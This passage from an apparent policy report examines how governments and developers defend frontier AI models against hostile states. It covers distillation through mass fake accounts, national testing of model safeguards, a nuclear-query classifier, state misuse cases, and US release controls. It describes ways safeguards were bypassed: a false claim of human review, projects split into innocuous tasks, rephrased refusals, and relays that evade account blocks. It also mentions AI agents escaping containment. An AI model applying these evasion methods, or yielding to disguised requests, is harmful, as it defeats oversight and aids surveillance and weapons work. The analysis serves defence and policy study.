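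Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' view that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Awareness is much weaker than direction or funding. On the public evidence, these are companies copying their competitors, and the government has not stopped them. That makes it hard to say whether an exclusion for state programmes would cover them. A developer can't find out from its traffic, where it can see thousands of accounts asking suspiciously similar questions but not who in Beijing knows about it.

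According to the advisory, the copiers hide by spreading requests over many accounts and sending them through the developer's own interface, cloud providers and resellers, including grey-market relays known as transfer stations. When the developer blocks one path, their software switches to another. They also check whether the developer has started altering the model's answers to spoil the copy. They most want the model's written reasoning, because a model that learns from the reasoning as well as the answers improves faster.

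An earlier case shows why this is hard to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could match. According to Just Security, OpenAI had told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had worked out how to get round its restrictions too.

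In its August risk report, Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if the copier got about 10,000 transcripts and the copy became clearly better at coding, hacking or biology. At the February rate, about 15 accounts could gather 10,000 exchanges. A transcript can contain many exchanges, so the attack would take more accounts than that, but still a tiny fraction of 24,000. A developer that closed 99% of the fraudulent accounts might therefore still fail to prevent a successful attack.

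The agencies recommend that developers check identities more strictly, look for patterns across accounts, payments and networks, and limit or change their models' answers when they suspect copying. They also want companies to share findings with one another and with the firms that carry their traffic. Large business customers produce some of the same signals as a copier, so a high volume of requests proves little by itself. The agencies have supplied names, methods and some good advice, but developers still have to block the copying themselves.

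Anthropic has tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training copies of it. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. For Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrites the passages Claude writes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on transcripts from real use. With the defences on, those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, while the results for biology were mixed. As of August, the rewriting covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

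The US government had promised that spring to fight distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, liked the sentiment but doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. A government has options that developers lack, such as restricting an offending company's access to American chips and markets. It is unclear whether that would work, because a company short of American chips has even more reason to save computing power through distillation.

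Anthropic said in its August report that each safeguard that closes off a legitimate-looking way to extract a model, including tighter customer checks and defences against distillation, makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A state that can no longer copy Claude through 24,000 false accounts may decide to bribe an engineer instead. Anthropic's defences are weakest against a bribed engineer, and no government has publicly taken responsibility for stopping one.

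## What safety institutes and national laboratories do about misuse by states

Governments play a different role when a foreign intelligence service uses a deployed model under a false name than when it tries to steal the model's weights. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test models for dangerous abilities and try to get past their safeguards. A US agency has also helped a developer build a safeguard against misuse related to nuclear weapons. Developers look for state users themselves and report some of them to governments.

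### Testing by agreement

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models for national security risks before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In May 2026, NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed testing agreements (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). A spokesperson said the two older agreements continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

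By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Specialists from other agencies can join in, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing is particularly useful for state threats, since the gaps in a foreign weapons programme are usually secret.

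CAISI has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, such as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Although it looks for dangers in American models, it is also charged with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

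CAISI has accepted the job of testing models, but it has not said the same about stopping a state from using one, and it currently lacks the power to do so. It can report a problem to the developer and to other agencies, but the developer decides what to do about it. NIST calls product improvements "voluntary".

There may also be a gap in the fourth of the five tests, the flow of information. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA decides when it is appropriate to share certain government assessments of models with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). There can be good reasons to keep such findings secret, but secrecy can leave a developer unaware of a weakness it could otherwise fix.

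CAISI also has a small operating budget, which IFP, a Washington think tank, puts at $15 million and considers too little for the work the administration has given it. On RAND's scale, a leading state could spend two thirds of that on a single ordinary operation. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January 2026 that it would benefit from more resources. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress protect CAISI's mission from political turnover and give it some leverage over other agencies.

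The British institute started with more money. The government set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute, and in February 2025 it changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" to stress threats such as weapons and cyber attacks. Part of the institute's advantage over CAISI comes from its leaders' connections in government. When Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the two bodies, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ. Those connections should make it easier for a warning about foreign hackers to reach the people who test models. But the institute is part of the technology ministry and has no statutory power to demand a model or block its release.

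Both institutes also attack safeguards, which helps more directly against misuse. Their staff tested Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. They found that a false claim that a human had already reviewed the conversation could bypass an early classifier entirely, and they built a sophisticated universal jailbreak. Anthropic fixed the weaknesses. A state's hackers could have found the same tricks, so this work makes misuse harder for them as well as for criminals. It is sensible for government staff to find weaknesses and the developer to fix them, but this depends on the developer inviting the staff to test its systems.

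### Which attacker the tests imitate

Testing a model without safeguards simulates an attacker who has already bypassed them, most obviously by stealing the weights. The UK institute tested OpenAI's Astra this way on a hardened network. Testing with the safeguards on simulates a skilled customer who tries one trick after another to get around them. Neither closely matches the behavior of the state-linked users whom Anthropic caught in 2026, most of whom got what they wanted by making each request look ordinary.

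One Iranian operator wanted malware and fake login pages to use against people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less well when the operator split the same project into ordinary web-development tasks across later, smaller sessions. Claude also refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese user linked to a municipal security service. After some rephrasing, however, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

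A tester imitating these users would have to spend weeks on a project, using several accounts and a cover story, and measure how much of the project got done. That takes far more work than scoring answers to a list of dangerous questions. It may also require models from more than one company. The operator of one research platform that Anthropic investigated wrote software that used a competitor's more permissive model for any biology request that Claude would refuse. No developer can test for that on its own. CAISI has agreements with five developers, so it is unusually well placed to try, though on $15 million a year it would have to give up other work.

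It also matters which weapons the tests cover. Hersman and Nelson complain that some developers publish tests of whether a model could help start a pandemic but don't say whether it could help with a chemical or an improvised explosive attack. Making sarin takes entirely different steps from growing a virus, so a good result on one test is little evidence about the other. CAISI's mandate includes chemical weapons but doesn't mention missiles, drones or torpedoes, which several of the state-linked users in Anthropic's report were working on.

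### The taskforce and the energy laboratories

In November 2024 the US government set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), under the institute that is now CAISI. It brought together staff from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, including the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The aim was for experts on weapons, hacking and disease to examine the same model together. TRAINS continued under the next administration, and in May 2026 NIST said that CAISI still convened it and that evaluators from across government regularly gave feedback through it.

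The TRAINS taskforce evaluates what models can do. Finding out whether a weapons laboratory is currently using a model requires examining customer accounts, which the taskforce is not involved in.

The Energy Department matters most on nuclear weapons, because its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the American stockpile and works to stop other countries from building bombs. Much of what it knows is secret by law, so a developer's staff can't lawfully collect the dangerous answers and check whether the model gives them. Without clearances, they may not even recognise a dangerous answer. In October 2024 President Biden asked the department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, according to Axios. NNSA had been working with Anthropic since that April.

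### A classifier for nuclear questions

The work with Anthropic went beyond testing and is the clearest case so far of a government and a developer sharing a safeguard. Anthropic described the result in 2025.

NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. They used what they learned to draw up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

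NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate more than 300 concerning and harmless prompts (FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

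In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

The second figure is only weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless conversations. If all the mistakes were missed weapons questions, an overall accuracy of 96.2% means that nearly three quarters of the roughly 300 prompts were concerning and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time. In practice, 1% would be a high rate, because genuine weapons questions are rare and the classifier would flag 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

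Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, used the added context to identify these as false alarms. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts sent by Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

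The classifier looks at what someone asks, so it applies equally to a student, a terrorist and a government physicist. This is a strength, because nobody has to identify the customer before the safeguard applies. The classifier would probably catch a state employee who asked openly for help with a weapon design. It is less likely to catch scientists in an experienced programme, who need less basic help and have every reason to disguise their requests. The published test used prompts whose correct labels were known, and its figures don't measure how well the classifier detects a question that someone has split up or hidden inside an innocent task.

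Some of the work in a nuclear weapons programme, such as buying parts, hardly looks nuclear. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a non-nuclear example from Russia, in which a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find Chinese middlemen for German magnetometers and to write enquiries that concealed the buyer. Anthropic found this hard to detect because each request was mundane on its own. A government could try to buy parts for enrichment equipment in the same way, and a list of signs of weapons design would probably not catch it.

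The classifier also protects only the traffic it monitors on one company's service. Anthropic offered to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but each developer decides whether to use it. The classifier does not cover models that others run from stolen or openly released weights.

By the five tests, NNSA has accepted part of the job of keeping Claude from helping a nuclear programme. It used its legal authority and experts to supply the knowledge and check the labels, and it exchanged information with Anthropic. Accountability is weaker, because Congress can question NNSA about the indicators but only Anthropic's management answers for a conversation that the classifier missed. Anthropic also describes no role for NNSA after a real alarm, when somebody would need to find out whether the user worked for a foreign weapons laboratory.

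The arrangement also turned out to depend on politics unrelated to nuclear questions. In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, because it wanted assurances about mass surveillance and about weapons that fire without human involvement. President Trump told federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Anthropic can keep running a classifier it already has, but an indicator list that NNSA no longer updates will slowly go out of date as foreign programmes and models change. CAISI's agreement with Anthropic was still in force that May.

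### What happens after a developer finds a state user

Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered secret weapons work, often by taking apart hardware found on a battlefield. Anthropic points out that an AI developer can now see some of it while engineers are still writing the code. Most of the cases in its September 2026 report came from its own investigations, but a research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner tipped it off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI supplied the lead for a case in Kenya. Anthropic doesn't credit a government with any of the discoveries.

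The table covers several of the cases, including one from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Each time, the company that ran the model closed the accounts.

| Who was using the model, and for what | Who found it | What the company says it passed on | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators linked to Russia, spying on Ukrainian and other European targets | Anthropic | Intelligence to authorities and industry "where appropriate" | In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on a method they used, stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi |
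| An Iran-linked user, compiling targeting handbooks on US naval forces | Anthropic | Threat intelligence to government authorities | Anthropic added detections for similar use |
| A platform serving virologists, including work on the chikungunya virus planned for a military institute | Anthropic, after its classifier blocked a request | Findings to government authorities and to other AI developers affected | The operator was back within days |
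| A cell in northern Yemen, writing guidance software for rockets and missiles | Anthropic | Threat information to public and private partners | The cell kept a simulation toolkit that works without Claude |
| A China-based military researcher, planning attacks on air defences, with 12 targets in Taiwan | Anthropic | No referral described for this case | The user also had another model running on an internal network |
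| A consultant, building a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Anthropic | No referral described for this case | The system stayed in operation on local models |
| A Chinese company working for provincial governments, posing as Americans angry about data centres | OpenAI | A public report, with no referral mentioned | The posts drew little or no response |

Closing accounts can work against an influence campaign before its content has found an audience. Safeguards can also push a state's researchers towards weaker models. One researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals could use only Anthropic's least capable models, because classifiers blocked the work on the better ones, and Anthropic judged the help they gave mostly clerical. In the Yemeni case, which was worse, the engineers returned within hours of a test firing that seems to have failed and asked Claude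 what had gone wrong.

A ban ends only the developer's part in the project. The Malian system monitors about 25 million SIM cards, and Anthropic cannot switch it off. The operator of the virology platform returned under new identities using consumer subscriptions, while the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners whose contracts prevent the storage of conversations. The chikungunya research also continued.

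Here a government could do things a company can't. The platform ran its traffic through American infrastructure to hide where its users were, and American authorities can go to court to obtain a server's records or seize the server. In September 2024 the Justice Department used such powers to seize 32 internet domains that it said a Russian state influence campaign was using. Anthropic says it worked with partners to take down the relay networks in the virology case, but it doesn't say whether those partners included a government.

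Neither Anthropic's September report nor OpenAI's June report describes an arrest, a sanction or an official warning that followed from these cases. That is weak evidence about what governments did, because prosecutions take years and agencies may respond without announcing it. The US Navy, for example, could change its habits after learning that somebody was collecting sailors' names from photograph captions, and would have no reason to say so. But the public can't tell from these cases whether any official was responsible for responding, and the first and fifth tests depend on that.

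The public response is easier to trace for distillation. US agencies issued their September advisory after complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a government can take up what developers report, add what its own agencies know and say publicly who is responsible. Governments may need to be more discreet in responding to spying on Ukraine or planning strikes on Taiwan than in responding to commercial copying.

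OpenAI and Google both respond to misuse by closing or disabling accounts. In February 2026 OpenAI closed accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026). In August it closed a cluster of accounts from Russia that was promoting a self-described expert institute based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Google's threat researchers reported in February that state-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia were using AI for research, choosing targets and phishing. One North Korean group had used Gemini to gather intelligence on its targets, according to the news site Security Affairs. Google (2026) said it had disabled the accounts involved.

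Unlike the other two, Google also investigates break-ins for victims, through its Mandiant business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines those investigations with what the company sees in Gemini. In May, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, and said that finding it early may have prevented a large attack. A company that sees both the attacker's requests and the resulting damage can judge much better whether a model made a difference.

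Most developers see only what happens on their own systems, and often they can't tell what it means. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya work into a weapon, though he was worried that a military institute was doing such research (The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026)). An intelligence agency might know a good deal about that institute. In another case, a small Russian team building a swarm of attack drones claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the team was not a state body. It banned the accounts anyway, because its rules forbid weapons work by any customer.

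A developer can therefore act against a state's user without proving that a state is involved. Knowing would help it decide how hard to look for the next account and whether to warn anyone. In most of the public record, information goes from developers to governments. Anthropic expects AI providers to keep learning about real threats that governments don't know of. One toxin researcher, for instance, had Claude help write progress reports for a national programme and asked it to keep the toxins' identities vague. That is useful intelligence, and a private company ends up deciding what it means and whom to tell.

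John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that it is uncomfortable for companies to make "value judgments at societal scale" with no democratic oversight (WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026)). He was speaking about safety decisions in general, but the point applies with some force to state misuse, where a company's guess about a foreign laboratory can decide whether any government hears of the suspected misuse. Hersman and Nelson's proposal for joint teams with security clearances would address part of this problem. The people reading the suspicious conversations could ask someone who knows the laboratory, and an official would share responsibility for the answer.

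## Government control over the release of models

In 2026 the US government began to decide who could use the most capable American models. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them, pressed OpenAI to hold another back, and asked several developers to stop some of their research. These measures control who may have a model, but they do not protect it from a state that tries to steal it.

Release controls help against false accounts and distillation, which only work on a model with outside customers. They don't prevent theft, so a model awaiting approval is as exposed to a hacker or a bribed engineer as one already on sale.

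### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). He told the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies to build a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.

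Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a developer that takes part asks the government whether its model is covered, gives officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", and chooses those partners together with the government. Some partners would operate critical infrastructure. A power company could then use the model to look for holes in its own systems before the public, or a foreign intelligence service with a false account, gets access to it. Trump also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can work on software flaws together.

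This helps defenders, including those defending against state hackers. But the tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at breaking into networks but could help a weapons laboratory design a new pathogen might never count as covered.

Taking part is also optional, since Trump's order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created one anyway, because he invoked no existing statute and Congress had not passed a new one, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

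### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used its existing powers under export control law, which governs who may receive sensitive American technology. It directed Anthropic to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5, which the company sold to the public, and Mythos 5, its invitation-only counterpart. The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

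The Commerce Department's letter did not explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

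Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem. Officials may also have known something they could not put in a letter, such as that a foreign intelligence service was already using the trick.

Even so, a ban on foreigners is an odd way to stop a hostile state, because it treats a nurse in Toronto the same as a Chinese military intelligence officer, who is more likely to have a false American identity. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality, which would be hard for a service with hundreds of millions of customers. The total shutdown worked against misuse, since for more than two weeks no state programme could reach either model through an account. But defenders also lost access, and the shutdown did not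 change where the weights were stored.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day. The notice, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, gives no reason for the change.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. It also suggests that the administration, which had been feuding with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, may have wanted to hurt the company more than it feared the model.

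The government also restrained OpenAI, a company it was not feuding with, although more gently, which counts somewhat against that suspicion. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI accepted this as the best way to reach wider access, but said it did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default".

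Vetting customers comes closer to defending against states than anything in the Anthropic directive does. If the government checked these organisations against its intelligence files, it helped keep state users out, at least until the wider release.

### A voluntary framework that outsiders can't read

By the end of June, some observers no longer believed the arrangement was voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the June order as an involuntary system of advance approval and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion from the other side of American politics. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by Lawfare, a site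 on national security law, also treats the arrangement as licensing in practice.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump on 9 September to release it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

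Some of this secrecy may be justified, because publishing a threshold would show foreign services which abilities worry the NSA most, and perhaps how to keep their own models from attracting attention. But the government could publish the procedure and keep the thresholds classified, much as the NRC does with its design basis threat. Currently, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer in the framework has to protect its weights from foreign theft, or whether any agency has promised to help.

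The NSA's role may also be larger than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it is unclear why officials hide it. He doesn't say which models they stopped or whether a threat from a foreign state was the reason.

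### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

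Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that frontier models are to have four layers of controls, and that federal legislation may follow. "Morally binding" presumably means no court will enforce the Accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

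Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House set deadlines for these measures. The six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The headline terms do not mention hostile states. The closest they come is a promise of protection against "unintended system access", which could mean a foreign hacker getting in or a model getting out, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The companies also have to create the teams, hire the auditors and run the controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

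The audits could still help a good deal against theft, because an auditor would have the inside access that RAND lacked. Their value depends on what the auditors have to check. If the January standards only require auditors to check whether a company follows its own policy, an auditor could pass Anthropic without considering the state attackers that its policy leaves out. If the standards instead set a required level of security, they could ease the competition problem among the signatories, as CMMC does among defence contractors.

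### The pause on code-breaking research

Cryptography was the issue on which the government came closest to acting specifically against a state threat. It scrambles bank transfers, private messages and military orders so that only someone with the right key can read them. Since the summer, according to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the underlying mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption in common use, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

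The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the *New York Times* broke the story on 3 December. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier. VandeHei reports that one fear behind the request was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

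The day before the story appeared, the NSA had publicly urged the owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the agency warns that "Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. A foreign service that copied a ministry's encrypted messages years ago could read them as soon as it had a working way to decrypt them. Moving to new encryption now protects future messages but not those already copied.

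Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

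The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They announced no pause and defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time and that slowing the work would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

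That came out of close cooperation, though it may sound like a refusal. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the two sides coordinated their public statements that day to calm fears. Reuters then reported that all three developers had in fact paused. According to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the Reuters story, Anthropic had been holding off since October and Google since November, and a report of OpenAI's pause had appeared on 30 November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

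The NSA was also considering permanent rules. These would require government security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit commercial users' use of models to look for weaknesses in encryption.

Critics doubt that such control can work. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that many of the researchers are not American and might have to abandon work they had started themselves. Some experts estimate that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert. He also pointed out that the NSA both breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, and that outsiders can't tell which side is giving the orders. In this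 episode the protective side seems to have had a strong influence, since an agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would hardly have told everyone to stop using the affected encryption.

### Taking charge, or taking a veto

The measures differ in what they are aimed at and in how much work the government takes on.

| Measure | Whom or what it is aimed at | What the government does | What the developer still has to do |
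|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Models that are very good at hacking, whoever uses them | Tests models and helps choose the first users | Guard the weights and watch for misuse |
| Directive of 12 June | All foreign nationals | Bars them from two models | Sort its customers by nationality or cut everyone off |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Organisations the government has not vetted | Vets the first users | Guard the weights, and screen users after wider release |
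| Accord of 29 September | Weak internal controls | Sets deadlines | Form safety teams, hire auditors and run the controls |
| Cryptography measures | Adversaries who collect encrypted data, and reportedly theft by China | Warns the public and asks for a pause | Keep the findings and the models secure |

The argument that the government is taking charge starts with the officials involved. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers than any other agency in the country, and its director now decides which models need special attention. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, leads Trump's AI task force. These officials are well placed to deal with threats from hostile states. They also acted before any known catastrophe, and VandeHei calls the episode "smart, proactive thinking", although he also talks of secret regulation.

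A government can also coordinate a pause among rival developers, which no developer can do for itself. Anthropic's main reason for not acting alone is that less careful rivals would overtake it. When the NSA asks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop the same research, none of them loses ground to the other two by agreeing. Chinese competitors remain a problem, but the pause at least leaves less research to steal.

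The clearance proposal goes further, because some staff in developers' most sensitive roles would undergo government background checks, which developers can't buy. But the rule would cover only code-breaking work, so it would exclude other engineers with access to the weights.

The opposing view is that the government has gained the power to block a release without accepting any duty to protect. Suppose a developer submits a new model for its 30-day review, and in the third week a foreign intelligence service copies the weights from the developer's servers. The developer has done what officials asked, but the thieves have the model before most of the people who will have to defend themselves against it. Congress could ask why the review took so long, but no official would answer for the badly guarded servers, so the handoff would fail the test of accountability.

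Withholding a model can make its theft more likely, because a hostile intelligence service that can't access the model through an account has more reason to steal it. Anthropic's defences against distillation can have the same effect. Whoever delays a release for security reasons therefore has more reason to care about how the developer guards the model in the meantime.

Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that safeguards have to cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. The cryptographic weaknesses came from models that no customer had used. A rule about release would not have covered those models, and the NSA had to rely on the companies to come forward and then be willing to stop.

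The use of export controls best fits the veto reading. The Commerce Department withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people by letter, without publishing a standard that other developers could follow. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a process, a developer could at least learn what it had to fix. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as "shadow AI policy", carried out through interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

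How far each view is right depends on the route a state takes. Officials have started to help guard against state programmes that use deployed models, most clearly by vetting the first users of GPT-5.6, although they have made no public commitment to do the same for the next model. On cryptography, the NSA has named the adversary's method, warned the targets and told them what to do. The view that government has a veto without a duty is much better supported on theft of the weights. Even the reported fear of Chinese theft led the NSA to ask the companies to stop producing something worth stealing, while the companies themselves tightened security around what they already had.

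A developer whose model the government has reviewed cannot claim that the government is also defending it, unless the unpublished framework promises protection.

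## Cases where no suitable government can take the job

People who say defence against states is a government's job rarely say which government they mean. The answer is obvious when Chinese hackers are on an American company's network. It is much less obvious when the state causing concern is the developer's own, or when the developer works under a government that other countries fear. It is also unclear who could help once anyone can download the model, or when the victims live somewhere with no public body able to protect them.

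### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still forbade "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

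The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two sides were arguing about who may rule out such uses, not about an actual operation.

Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts if its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that no American company had publicly received the label before.

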